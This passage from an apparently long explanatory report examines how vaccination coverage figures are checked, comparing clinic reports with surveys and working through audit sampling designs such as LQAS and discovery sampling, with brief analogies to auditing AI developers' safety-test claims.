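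The study measures the effect of everything Gavi did, including supplying vaccines, so it can't show that paying $20 a child was a good way to spend the money. Jaupart and colleagues also disagree with an earlier study that compared countries just above and below the income limit for Gavi's support and found mostly no significant effect. They attribute that result to the earlier study's small sample.

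### Causes that need no dishonesty

Roll-Hansen's team visited Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia in 2009 and interviewed officials and health workers to find out how the errors arose. The team spent only a week or two in each country, so the visits can show how errors occur but not how common they are.

Outdated population figures are the most familiar cause, but correcting them does not always bring reported coverage closer to the truth. In Maputo, Mozambique's capital, officials had estimated the number of infants as a flat percentage of the population, although cities usually have proportionally fewer infants than the countryside. When the team used new census data, the city's coverage rose from 66% to 120%. The old target was nearly twice the new one, which had hidden that clinics were reporting more doses than the city had infants.

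Population figures also affect the calculation of overpayments. A survey gives a percentage, so Lim and colleagues had to multiply it by the number of infants to find how many children had been vaccinated. For India in 2004, the number of infants was 23.6 million going by one source and 25.7 million going by another. If the population figure is too low, the survey-based count of vaccinated children will be too low as well, and an accurate report will appear inflated.

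Some clinics counted doses that nobody had given, without intending to deceive. Staff at some Mozambican clinics collected the vaccination cards of all the waiting children and recorded a vaccination for each one before a nurse had decided whether the child needed it. Others filled in the tally sheet from memory at the end of the month. In Malawi, health workers often repeated a vaccination if the family had lost the child's record and nobody knew which doses the child had received. The repeat doses were actually given, but they raised the count without adding newly vaccinated children. The effect is probably small, since four in five Malawian children had a record.

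Clinics also vaccinate children outside the target population. Some are too old, as in Tanzania's catch-up campaign, and others live elsewhere. Vaccination was free in Malawi, and mothers from Mozambique commonly crossed the border to have their children vaccinated. The Malawian clinics counted those doses correctly, but a survey of Malawian households would not include the children. The six districts with the widest gaps between clinic and survey figures were all on the Mozambican border.

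More complete reporting could have the same effect. If a government used Gavi's money to collect reports from clinics that had previously sent none, its count would rise even if no more children were vaccinated. The increase would begin after the country joined the scheme, so it would look like an effect of the payments in Lim and colleagues' regression. Comparing DTP3 with another vaccine largely avoids this problem, because when a clinic's report is missing, its doses are usually missing from the counts for every vaccine.

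Other false reports were deliberate but had nothing to do with Gavi's rewards. Many clinics ran their freezers on gas, and when deliveries were late, vaccine spoiled. Staff might then report vaccinations that never happened to account for the wasted doses. An earlier study in Mozambique, by Mavimbe, Braa and Bjune, found that pressure to meet targets encouraged over-reporting and that supervision was mostly criticism. Nurses who fear their supervisors have a reason to inflate their figures even if they don't know about the $20 reward.

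*Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* (Wetherill, Lee and Dietz, 2017) reviewed 26 studies and reached a similar view. The most common themes were staff shortages and poor record-keeping in clinics, though some studies also linked over-reporting to targets, payments and threats to cut salaries. The review's evidence on the effect of Gavi's payments is Lim and colleagues' study, so it does not provide independent support on that point. It also found no research measuring how much outdated population figures contribute to the problem.

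### When is a gap evidence of lying?

When Lim and colleagues published their results, the Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring of Immunization* (2008) predicted that some readers would see them as proof of corruption. The researchers had not made that claim. The University of Washington's press release includes the admission that "we don't know exactly why there is such a striking gap".

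Even a very large gap between reported and surveyed coverage is weak evidence of lying if honest errors commonly produce large gaps. Suppose that 90% of dishonest vaccination programmes report coverage at least 20 points above a survey, and that 60% of honest ones do so by mistake. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a government was lying should raise that to only 27% after seeing such a gap. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

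A gap is stronger evidence if it grows only for the figure that earns money, or if it appears soon after payments begin. But an investigator has to trace individual entries to learn who inflated the figures and whether they meant to. Mozambique's old tally sheets had no names, so nobody could check whether a particular mark stood for a real child. Malawi's registers listed each child's name, address and date of birth, so an investigator could visit the family and ask.

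The same applies to an AI developer that reports 500 safety tests when an auditor can find only 400. The developer may have invented the other 100, or it may have counted repeat runs that the auditor left out. The auditor can tell which happened only if the developer's logs identify each run and the model version it tested.

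## When is the independent survey the figure that is wrong?

The comparisons so far mostly treat the survey as the better figure. To test that, researchers need a third source more accurate than both the survey and the clinics' reports, and few poorer countries have one. Part of Kilifi County, on the Kenyan coast, does. Fieldworkers there visit every household about every four months to record births, deaths and moves. Clinics record each vaccination on laptops that match the child to this population register. Adetifa, Karia and colleagues (2018), in *Coverage and timeliness of vaccination and the validity of routine estimates*, used the resulting registry to check two other sets of figures for 2014:

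| Vaccine | Registry | DHS | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 93.4% | 94.3% | 98.4% |
| Polio, third dose | 91.4% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| DTP3 | 91.7% | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| Pneumococcal, third dose | 91.5% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Measles, first dose | 84.0% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| All recommended doses | 81.4% | 71.5% | 67.2% |

For three of the five vaccines, the DHS figure was 4 to 7 points too low. The administrative figures were within about a point of the registry, except for BCG, which was 5 points too high. A government that changed its DTP3 figure to match the survey would have made that figure less accurate.

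Chance may explain much of the survey's error. The DHS included only 144 children in Kilifi, while the registry followed 6,790. The survey's 95% interval for DTP3 ran from 81.0% to 92.4%, which includes the registry's figure, although its interval for polio ended just below the registry's polio figure. The registry also covers only part of the county and leaves out children who moved in. The comparison is therefore evidence that a survey can be wrong in one place, not that the DHS generally understates coverage.

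The administrative figures may have been accurate partly by luck, and Adetifa and colleagues allow that the totals were "fortuitously accurate". At individual clinics, reported DTP3 coverage ranged from 52% to 145%, and BCG coverage from 20% to 384%. Some parents probably took their children to a clinic outside their area, which would inflate one clinic's figure and lower another's without changing the county total.

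Both sources greatly underestimated the share of children who had received every recommended dose. Accurate totals for each vaccine don't show whether the same children received all of them. Finding that out requires linking each child's records.

### Common survey errors

Missing vaccination cards cause many of the problems. Cutts and colleagues note that a card may be lost or locked away, or the interviewer may not give the mother enough time to find it. Mothers' memories have become a weaker substitute because added vaccines have made schedules more complicated. The direction of the error is hard to predict. Adetifa and colleagues cite a review in which relying on memory alone overstated coverage, relying on cards alone understated it, and combining the two could do either.

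WHO and UNICEF correct for mothers forgetting the later doses in a vaccine series. They assume that children without vaccination cards who start a series are as likely to finish it as children with cards. Suppose that 90% of children with cards had the first DTP dose and 81% had the third, so nine in ten of those who started also finished. If mothers of children without cards report that 60% had the first dose, the corrected figure for the third is 54%, even if the mothers reported a third dose for only 20%. The corrected figure is too high if children without cards are in fact more likely to miss later doses.

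Sometimes the records exist but interviewers look in the wrong place. In Albania, health centres kept children's vaccination records, but interviewers for a 2000 survey visited only homes. *A Formal Representation of the WHO and UNICEF Estimates* (Burton, Kowalski and colleagues, 2012) reports that WHO and UNICEF rejected the results.

An incomplete sampling frame usually makes vaccination coverage look too high. Recent migrants, people in conflict zones and residents of fast-growing city districts are often missing from household lists, and vaccination teams tend to miss the same people. Interviewers can add to the bias by replacing an empty house with the one next door, because the parents who are out may be working in the fields all day and may also have no time to visit a clinic.

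Surveys also leave out children who have died, and these children are less likely to have been vaccinated. Adetifa and colleagues measured this effect with the registry. They first followed every child from birth, then counted only those still living in the area at age one, as a survey would. The second method gave DTP3 coverage about 2 percentage points higher. The difference would probably be larger in places with higher infant mortality.

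These errors can partly cancel out, as errors in administrative coverage can. A survey may miss unvaccinated children in a new settlement and also miss doses that mothers elsewhere have forgotten. Interviewing more families in the same way would fix neither problem.

### Two large American surveys

In 2021, two very large surveys greatly overstated how many American adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared them and a much smaller survey with the official count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

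| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4 points |

Here the official record was the benchmark, so the comparison depends on its accuracy. The CDC revised its past figures as late reports arrived, which could change an initial count by about 5%. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that the revised count was still 5% too high or too low. Under these assumptions, the Facebook survey's error ranged from 14 to 20 points, so late reporting could not account for it. A larger, systematic error in the CDC's count could still have affected the result.

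The two large surveys reached unrepresentative groups. One recruited active Facebook users, and the other could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number. People without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points in the Facebook survey. Its organisers weighted the responses by age and sex but not by education. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high.

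Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access. Bradley and colleagues tested how much its weighting mattered by reweighting one round using only age and sex, as in the Facebook survey. The estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook at about the same time, so better recruitment seems to have mattered more than better weighting. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, as two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC's figure.

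### Why 250,000 answers can be worth ten

Bradley and colleagues analysed the errors with a formula that one of them, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had published in 2018:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × σ

Here *N* is the number of people in the population and *n* is the number who answer. The first term, ρ, is the correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated. If vaccinated people are more likely to answer, ρ is positive and the survey overstates coverage. The middle term grows as the share of people who answer shrinks. The last term, σ, measures how much people differ in vaccination status. Because vaccination is a yes-or-no outcome, σ equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true vaccination rate, and it is largest when half the population is vaccinated.

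In late April 2021, the CDC put coverage at 57% and the Facebook survey at 73%, according to an earlier version of the study, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues' *Are We There Yet?* (2021). There were about 255 million adults. Because the survey gave some answers more weight than others, its 250,000 responses carried about as much information as 170,000 equally weighted ones. With the study's value of 0.008 for ρ, the error is roughly:

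0.008 × √((255,000,000 − 170,000) / 170,000) × √(0.57 × 0.43) ≈ 0.008 × 38.7 × 0.495 ≈ 0.15

That is 15 points, close to the actual 16. The researchers calculated ρ from the known error, so the match is not independent confirmation, and ρ also includes any error from people who wrongly said they were vaccinated. The formula does show how small a correlation can make a survey badly wrong. A correlation of 0.008 would normally seem negligible, but it is about 130 times what chance would typically produce in a random sample from this population.

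A simpler calculation shows why more responses don't help. If 57% of adults are vaccinated and they are twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the vaccinated share of responses is:

(0.57 × 2) / (0.57 × 2 + 0.43) ≈ 73%

This matches the Facebook survey's figure, although nobody measured whether vaccinated people were twice as likely to answer. The result is the same whether the survey invites a thousand people or a hundred million.

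To compare the biased survey with a random one, Bradley and colleagues asked how small a random sample would have to be to produce an equally large error. The typical error of a random sample of *m* people is σ/√*m*. Setting this equal to 0.16 gives:

*m* = σ² / error² = 0.245 / 0.0256 ≈ 10

The Facebook survey's 250,000 responses estimated national coverage about as accurately as a random sample of ten people would have. The survey was also more misleading, because a sample of ten is obviously unreliable. In late March, the survey's 95% interval ran from 52.6% to 53.1%, when the official figure was about 40%.

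An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake. If the developer's staff are more likely to save the logs of safety tests that went well, reading 250,000 logs instead of 1,000 would make the auditor more confident in the result without correcting it.

### Surveys above the official count in 36 countries

*Are Vaccination Campaigns Misinformed?*, by Markhof, Wollburg and Zezza, reports an average gap of 47% between telephone surveys and official records of COVID-19 vaccination. The gap is relative, so where the official figure was 15%, a survey might have given about 22%.

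To measure how much of this was survey error, the researchers ran six experiments in sub-Saharan Africa, each changing one part of a survey's design. Markhof reports in *Did COVID-19 vaccination in Africa progress quicker than we thought?* that the choice of respondent mattered most. Interviewers often speak to whoever knows most about the household, such as its head, so their samples contain too many men and older people. Choosing a household member at random, or asking one person about everyone in the household, reduced the gap by 42% on average.

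Other changes made little difference. The gap was just as large when interviewers visited in person, and when the researchers used a nationally representative sample of households instead of only those in the telephone survey, so phone ownership was probably not the main cause. Telling respondents which answer the interviewers expected did not change the results either. This is some evidence that people weren't saying what they thought interviewers wanted to hear, but it doesn't rule out false answers given for other reasons.

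After the correction for who answered, survey estimates of vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa were still 9 points above the official records, which put coverage at barely 15% in most of those countries. Markhof attributes at least some of this gap to slow reporting. About two thirds of countries in the region went at least two months without updating their figures, and over half reported jumps of at least 5 points between updates. Sources also disagreed about population size. The researchers could not test the official records as rigorously as the surveys, so they can't say how much of the gap these problems explain.

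If the corrected surveys are right, The Gambia reached 20% coverage a year earlier than its official record shows, and Kenya at least five months earlier. Such lags in the official record matter to anyone deciding where to send vaccine.

Two other reports on COVID-19 surveys suggest more caution about the survey figures. *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs* (Collins, 2024) compared results from 14 countries and also found that self-reports usually gave much higher coverage than official records. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Vaccine Acceptance and Uptake Brief* (2024) adds that the two figures were closer when surveyors recruited people in person, whether they then interviewed them face to face or by telephone. This is compatible with Markhof's finding that the method of interview made little difference.

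### How WHO and UNICEF choose between figures

Someone has to decide which figure to use when a report and a survey disagree. For national vaccination coverage, a joint working group from WHO and UNICEF makes that decision every year, country by country. Burton and colleagues' 2012 paper sets out its rules, which the group had turned into a computer program:

1. **Remove implausible data.** The program discards reported coverage of 100% or more and sudden jumps from one year to the next. It also discards surveys with fewer than 300 children or the wrong age group. Where mothers' memories may have affected later doses, it applies the correction for forgetting.
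2. **Compare the sources in survey years.** If the report and the survey are within 10 percentage points of each other, the estimate is the reported figure. If they are further apart, it is the survey figure.
3. **Fill in the other years.** Where the surveys before and after support the reports, the program uses the reported figures. Otherwise it keeps the trend in the reports but moves it to the surveys' level. If a country reported 90% in a year when a survey found 70%, and then reported 92% the next year, the new estimate would be about 72%.
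4. **Check the vaccines against each other.** More children can't have had a third dose than a first, for example, so the program adjusts figures that imply this.

The working group can overrule any of these steps if it records a reason. For instance, it might accept a sudden fall in coverage if it knows that the country ran out of vaccine. It also sends draft estimates to each government for comment. This brings in local knowledge, but it lets the government whose report is in question argue for its own figure.

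The 10-point rule favours the report and can change the estimate abruptly. If a country reports 90%, a survey result of 81% leaves the estimate at 90%, but a result of 79% lowers it to 79%. A 2-point difference between surveys, well within normal sampling error, thus moves the estimate by 11 points. A government that overstated coverage by 8 points every year could also pass every comparison with an accurate survey. The rule was still in use for the estimates published in July 2025, according to *Infant vaccination coverage trajectories and immunisation system archetypes*.

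The group's own members have acknowledged that the method is subjective. Burton, Monasch and colleagues (2009) wrote in *WHO and UNICEF estimates of national infant immunization coverage* that they had "no theoretical foundation for selecting rules" and had not validated them. They thought any estimate could be wrong by at least 3 points and perhaps by as much as 20, but the published figures included no margin of error.

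Outside researchers have made similar criticisms. According to *Measuring routine childhood vaccination coverage in 204 countries and territories, 1980–2019*, WHO and UNICEF adjust reports only when a survey from the same year differs by 10 points or more, whereas a statistical model can also use trends in the bias. This is slightly unfair, because the third step also applies corrections to neighbouring years. But a country with no surveys gets no such correction, however inaccurate its reports.

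Statistical models also have problems. Burton and colleagues compared 3,864 WHO and UNICEF estimates with those from Lim and colleagues' model, and 77% fell within the model's uncertainty intervals. Some of the rest differed widely. For Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide, WHO and UNICEF accepted a reported collapse in coverage to 23%, while the model estimated 89%. For Equatorial Guinea in 1990, WHO and UNICEF estimated 77% and the model 12.5%, mainly because the model's designers had excluded two surveys that the agencies accepted.

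*Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Approaches for Combining Information From Multiple Data Sources* (Utazi, Jochem and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that does give a range of uncertainty. The team includes WHO and UNICEF staff. Their model treats administrative data, official estimates and surveys as three imperfect measurements of the same unknown coverage, each with its own bias. For 2000 to 2019, the median difference from the existing estimates was about 2 points, though differences were often larger in Africa. Both sets of estimates draw on much the same data, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

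The model still relies on judgement. Surveys supplied only 7% of the data, so the researchers built in the assumption that surveys vary little around the true figure, which pulls the model's estimates towards the survey figures. They did this because experts consider surveys more reliable, even though it made the model fit the data less well overall.

Neither method can make up for missing surveys. Countries submitted 18 national vaccination surveys for 2025, down from 50 a year earlier, according to the Oman Observer's *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system*. With fewer surveys, more of the estimates will depend on governments' reports and on corrections from earlier years.

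## How do the sampling designs work?

Cutts and colleagues estimate that a household survey with a properly random sample takes at least 12 months from planning to final report. An auditor who only wants to check whether clinics added up their records correctly, or whether one district reached its target, can use a smaller and faster design. Whatever the design, the auditor has to draw the cases at random. The sample then differs from the full list only by chance, and the auditor can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

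### Recounting a sample of clinics

*The immunization data quality audit* (Ronveaux, Rickert and colleagues) describes how Gavi's recount audits worked in 27 countries in 2002 and 2003. The auditors drew four districts per country, with each district's chance of selection proportional to the number of DTP3 doses it had reported. They visited up to six clinics in each district and recounted the previous year's doses from the paper records.

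Errors can arise when a clinic reports to its district or when the district reports to the ministry, so the verification factor for a district has two parts:

verification factor = (doses recounted at the clinics ÷ doses those clinics reported, according to the district's files) × (all doses in the district's files ÷ doses the ministry has on file for the district)

Suppose auditors recount 2,700 doses at six clinics that had reported 3,000, a ratio of 0.90. The district's files show 19,000 doses in total, but the ministry recorded 20,000, a ratio of 0.95. The verification factor is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

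Drawing districts in proportion to their reported doses makes it simple to estimate the national figure. Let *R* be the number of doses reported nationally, *Rᵢ* the number reported for district *i*, and *Tᵢ* the number that a full recount of that district would find. The district's chance of selection on any one draw is *Rᵢ*/*R*, and its verification factor is *Tᵢ*/*Rᵢ*. Averaged over many draws, the result would be:

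Σ (*Rᵢ*/*R*) × (*Tᵢ*/*Rᵢ*) = Σ *Tᵢ* / *R*

The national factor is the number of doses that auditors could verify nationwide, divided by the number reported. The average of a few districts' factors estimates it.

With only four districts, the estimate is imprecise. If *s* is the standard deviation of the districts' factors and *m* is the number of districts, the 95% margin of error is *t* × *s*/√*m*, where *t* is 3.18 for four districts. Suppose the four factors are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55. Their average is 0.80 and *s* is 0.18, so the margin is 0.28 and the true national factor could be from about 0.52 to 1.08. Ronveaux and colleagues found wide intervals for most countries. They had based the sample size on how many places two teams could visit in two weeks.

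A low factor can also have more than one cause. Of the 557 clinics in the audits, 40% had reported more doses than the auditors could verify. In just over half of these, the records existed but gave a different total. In about a third, the records were missing, often because staff had not kept the previous year's tally sheets. The auditors also asked health workers to fill in vaccination cards for 20 imaginary children, and only 59% completed every card correctly, so some mistakes probably enter the records at the first step.

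A good overall factor can hide bad ones at individual clinics. *Auditing the Immunization Data Quality from Routine Reports in Shangyu District* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found a factor of 0.98 for the Chinese district as a whole, but the factors for the 20 clinics ranged from 0.57 to 1.07.

A recount can't show whether the recorded doses reached real children, so to test this the auditor has to go from the register to the family. Researchers in Malawi did this for *Descriptive study of measles vaccination second dose reporting*. They listed children from clinic registers, drew a systematic sample and visited those children at home. Such visits can expose invented entries, but they miss children whom no clinic registered, because the register is the sampling frame.

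### Surveying households in clusters

To find out what share of all children are vaccinated, interviewers have to start from households instead of clinics. A simple random sample of 210 children could mean travelling to 210 villages. In 1982, WHO described a cheaper design with 30 clusters of seven children. Cutts and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Draw 30 villages or neighbourhoods, with larger ones more likely to be selected.
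2. Go to the centre of each, choose a direction at random, and count the houses from there to the edge.
3. Pick one of those houses at random and start there.
4. Continue to the neighbouring houses until the sample includes seven children aged 12 to 23 months.

The disadvantage is that neighbours tend to be alike. If one child in a village is unvaccinated because the clinic is far away, the next child probably is too, so the second interview adds less information than an interview in another village would.

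The design effect measures this loss. Let *m* be the number of children per cluster and *k* the number of clusters. Let σ² be the variance of one child's vaccination status, and let ρ be the correlation between two children in the same cluster. (This ρ has nothing to do with the one in Bradley and colleagues' formula for survey error.) The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of *m* individual variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of children:

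*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Adding up *k* independent clusters multiplies this by *k*. To turn the total into an average, we divide by the square of the sample size, (*km*)²:

variance of the estimate = σ²/(*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first part, σ²/(*km*), is the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. The part in brackets is the design effect. If ρ is 0, people in the same cluster are no more alike than people in different clusters, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, everyone in a cluster has the same status, the design effect is *m*, and 210 interviews provide only as much information as 30 independent ones.

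With seven children per cluster and ρ = 1/6, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 1/6 = 2. The 210 children then provide as much information as 105 chosen independently. If coverage is *p* and the sample size is *n*, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(design effect × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is widest when half the children are vaccinated. It is then 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/210), or 9.6 percentage points, just within the design's target of 10. With five children per cluster, the margin would have been more than 10 points.

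For the same number of interviews, more clusters with fewer children in each give a more precise result:

| Clusters × children | Design effect if ρ = 1/6 | Equivalent simple random sample | Margin at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 21 | 4.3 | 48 | ±14.1 points |
| 30 × 7 | 2.0 | 105 | ±9.6 points |
| 70 × 3 | 1.3 | 158 | ±7.8 points |
| 210 × 1 | 1.0 | 210 | ±6.8 points |

Survey designers have to guess the design effect in advance. *Whom and Where Are We Not Vaccinating?* covers a 2010 meningitis vaccination campaign in Niger, where researchers expected 85% coverage and wanted a margin of 5 points. They assumed a design effect of 2, for which the formula requires 392 people, and planned for 450 in 30 clusters of 15. With 15 people per cluster, a design effect of 2 implies a ρ of only 1/14. If ρ had been 1/6, the design effect would have been 3.3 and the margin 6 points.

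The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for bias in how households are selected. The classic method starts from the centre of the village, where families may live closer to the clinic. Interviewers also can't calculate how likely each household was to be selected. WHO now recommends selecting households at random too.

Interviewing more people also doesn't correct errors in their answers. In Ethiopia's 2012 immunisation survey, interviewers found clinic records for 595 children who had no card at home. Pond and colleagues found that 78% of these children had received DTP3 according to the records, but only 47% according to their caregivers' memory.

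### Passing or failing a district

A national estimate doesn't show which districts need help. Cutts and colleagues point out that a country with 150 districts would need 150 times the sample to estimate coverage in each district as precisely as in the country as a whole. Lot quality assurance sampling requires far fewer interviews because it only classifies each district as passing or failing.

Lot quality assurance sampling comes from factories of the 1920s, where inspectors tested a few items from each batch, or "lot", and accepted or rejected the whole batch. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes WHO and UNICEF, adopted it in 2009 to check vaccination campaigns. Its 2012 field manual, *Assessing Vaccination Coverage Levels Using Clustered Lot Quality Assurance Sampling*, treats a district or part of one as the lot. Surveyors visit six clusters within a few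 days of the campaign, choose ten households in each, and pick one child under five at random from each household. Vaccinators mark each vaccinated child's finger with indelible ink, so surveyors check for the mark and don't rely on parents' memories.

The number of unmarked children among the 60 decides the result:

- **0 to 3:** the area passes, with coverage probably at or above 90%.
- **4 to 8:** the area gets a warning, and officials look at other evidence.
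- **9 or more:** the area fails, and officials consider repeating the campaign.

Pakistan still used the pass mark of three in June 2025, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Report of TAG Meeting Islamabad Pakistan 24 26 June 2025* (2025). The current international guidance, the Initiative's *Standard Operating Procedures for responding to a poliovirus event or outbreak* (2026), sets a goal of more than 80% of lots passing "at 90% threshold". The numbers have varied by place. The Initiative's *Best practice for monitoring the quality of polio eradication campaign performance* (2018) includes an example with 50 children, in which an area fails if more than four are unvaccinated.

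If *q* is the true share of unvaccinated children, the chance of finding exactly *x* of them in a simple random sample of 60 is:

C(60, *x*) × *q*ˣ × (1 − *q*)⁶⁰⁻ˣ

Here C(60, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* children out of 60. The chance of passing is the sum of this for *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At 90% coverage, *q* is 0.1 and the four terms are 0.2%, 1.2%, 3.9% and 8.4%, which add up to about 14%. The same calculation for other coverage levels gives:

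| True coverage | Pass | Warning | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 65% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| 85% | 1.5% | 43% | 56% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

The rule is strict enough that an area with 80% coverage has about one chance in a thousand of passing, so a pass is good evidence that coverage is above 80%. But an area exactly at the 90% target will usually not pass. If all areas had the same coverage, that coverage would have to be about 96% for four in five to pass.

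Designers can choose other balances between the two errors. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* describes the usual approach, which is to set one level of coverage that is clearly too low and another that is clearly good enough, then find a sample size and pass mark that make both errors unlikely. In Niger, the researchers chose 70% and 90%. They sampled 30 people per group and passed the group if no more than five were unvaccinated. A group with 70% coverage then had an 8% chance of passing, and a group with 90% coverage had a 7% chance of failing.

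*Intervene before leaving*, a study of a campaign in Sierra Leone, calls the range between the two levels the "grey area". For example, a group in Niger with 80% coverage would have passed 43% of the time. Only a larger sample can narrow the grey area without making one of the errors more likely.

#### Clusters and missing households

The percentages in the table assume a simple random sample, but the surveyors visit clusters. Suppose an area's average coverage is 90%, but half of its villages have 100% and the other half 80%. Because surveyors who draw six villages may happen to get mostly high-coverage ones, the area's chance of passing rises from 14% to 24%. The polio manual warns that errors can reach 20% where coverage varies greatly between clusters.

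A simulation with field data from Mali gave more reassuring results. According to *Performance of small cluster surveys and the clustered LQAS design*, the method identified every area with coverage below the lower threshold, and its only mistakes were to fail some areas with good coverage. It also needed only a third as many interviews as the researchers' cluster survey. Surveyors could have done even fewer by stopping once they had found too many unvaccinated children for the area to pass.

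Missing households are a more serious problem. If nobody is home, surveyors go to the next house, and in Pakistan they may skip up to 30% of the sampled households in an area. The programme's advisers have proposed adding the children whom the surveyors probably missed. If *x* is the number of unvaccinated children found, *n* the number of skipped households and *p* the expected share of unvaccinated children in them, the simpler version of their rule is that an area passes only if:

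*x* + *np* < 4

Suppose surveyors find two unvaccinated children and skip 15 households. If 10% of the children in the skipped households are unvaccinated, the estimated total of unvaccinated children is 3.5 and the area passes, but at 20% the total is 5 and it doesn't. The result depends on the estimate of this share, *p*, which the advisers suggest taking from return visits and other data. The most cautious option is to count every skipped household as a failure.

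Surveyors may also be unable to reach whole communities. allAfrica's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* reports that Pakistan's national and provincial pass rates were consistently high, while vaccinators had still not reached more than 250,000 children in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, mainly because of insecurity. Those areas are probably too dangerous for surveyors as well.

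The method can still show a programme getting worse. In the Pakistani district of Chaman, 21 of 24 lots passed in 2020 but only 8 of 16 in 2023, according to *Contributing factors to declining vaccination campaign quality and resurgence of polio cases*.

### Looking for a single violation

Auditors use discovery sampling when even one violation matters, such as an invented entry in a clinic register. They calculate how many cases they need to examine to be reasonably sure of finding at least one violation, if violations are more common than some chosen rate.

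If a share *p* of cases are violations, a randomly drawn case is clean with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For confidence *C* of finding at least one violation, this must be no more than 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. For 95% confidence and a 5% violation rate, the formula gives −2.996/−0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases. An auditor checking a clinic register, for example, would draw 59 entries at random and visit those families. If at least 5% of the entries were false, the auditor would have at least a 95% chance of drawing one or more false entries.

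The auditor needs 299 cases for a 1% rate and 2,995 for a 0.1% rate. When *p* is small, the number needed is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

The formula assumes that the list is much longer than the sample. On a short list, each clean case that the auditor removes makes the remaining cases more likely to include a violation. If the list has *N* cases and *D* of them are violations, the chance of missing them all is:

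C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

The top of the fraction is the number of possible samples that contain only clean cases, and the bottom is the number of all possible samples. The auditor needs the smallest *n* that brings this fraction down to 1 − *C*. For 95% confidence, the sample sizes are:

| Violation rate | Very long list | 1,000 cases | 100 cases | 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 57 | 45 | 19 |
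| 1% | 299 | 258 | 95 | – |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 | – | – |

A dash means the list is too short to contain even one violation at that rate. If a list contains exactly one violation, the chance of finding it is *n*/*N*, the share of the list the auditor examines. Sampling therefore saves almost no work when the list is short and a single violation would matter.

Both formulas also assume that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor notices only half of them, the rate in the first formula has to be halved. Finding violations that occur in 1% of cases would then take a sample of 598 cases instead of 299.

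#### What a clean sample shows

If the auditor examines 59 cases and finds no violations, this is good evidence against a violation rate of 5% or more, since such a rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. It is weak evidence against a rate of 1%, which would produce a clean sample 55% of the time. In a register of 100,000 children, a 1% violation rate would mean 1,000 false entries.

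The probability that the violation rate is below 5% depends partly on what the auditor had reason to believe before sampling, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95%. Suppose a clinic has either no false entries or 5% false entries. An auditor who was 90% sure beforehand that the clinic was falsifying entries should be about 30% sure after 59 clean cases. An auditor who thought the two possibilities equally likely should go from 50% to about 5%.

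If the auditor finds a violation, the claim that there were none is false, but the auditor still knows little about how common violations are. One violation in 59 cases is compatible with any rate from below 0.1% to about 9%. To estimate the rate, the auditor would need a larger sample.

None of these calculations apply if the audited organisation chose the cases.

### Comparing the four designs

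| Design | What it estimates | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount audit | The share of reported doses that clinic records support | Clinics have kept their records | Doses recorded but never given, and errors in the target population |
| Household cluster survey | The share of children vaccinated, with a margin of error | The list of households is complete, and cards or memories are accurate | Families missing from the list, and differences between small areas |
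| Lot quality assurance sampling | Whether an area has probably reached its target | Selection is random and coverage is similar across the area | The exact coverage, and pockets of unvaccinated children in areas that pass |
| Discovery sampling | An upper limit on the violation rate, if the sample is clean | The list is complete and the auditor recognises every violation | Violations too rare for the sample size, and cases missing from the list |

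The same data can lead to different conclusions depending on the question. Suppose an auditor examines a simple random sample of 60 cases and finds three violations. The estimated compliance rate is 95%, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 99%. Under the polio rule, this result is a pass. Discovery sampling is the same test with a pass mark of zero, so the first violation would have disproved a claim of full compliance. An auditor therefore has to decide before drawing the sample how many violations are acceptable. Otherwise, the audited organisation can argue afterwards for whichever reading suits it.

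## What do AI developers say about their own compliance, and what have outsiders found?

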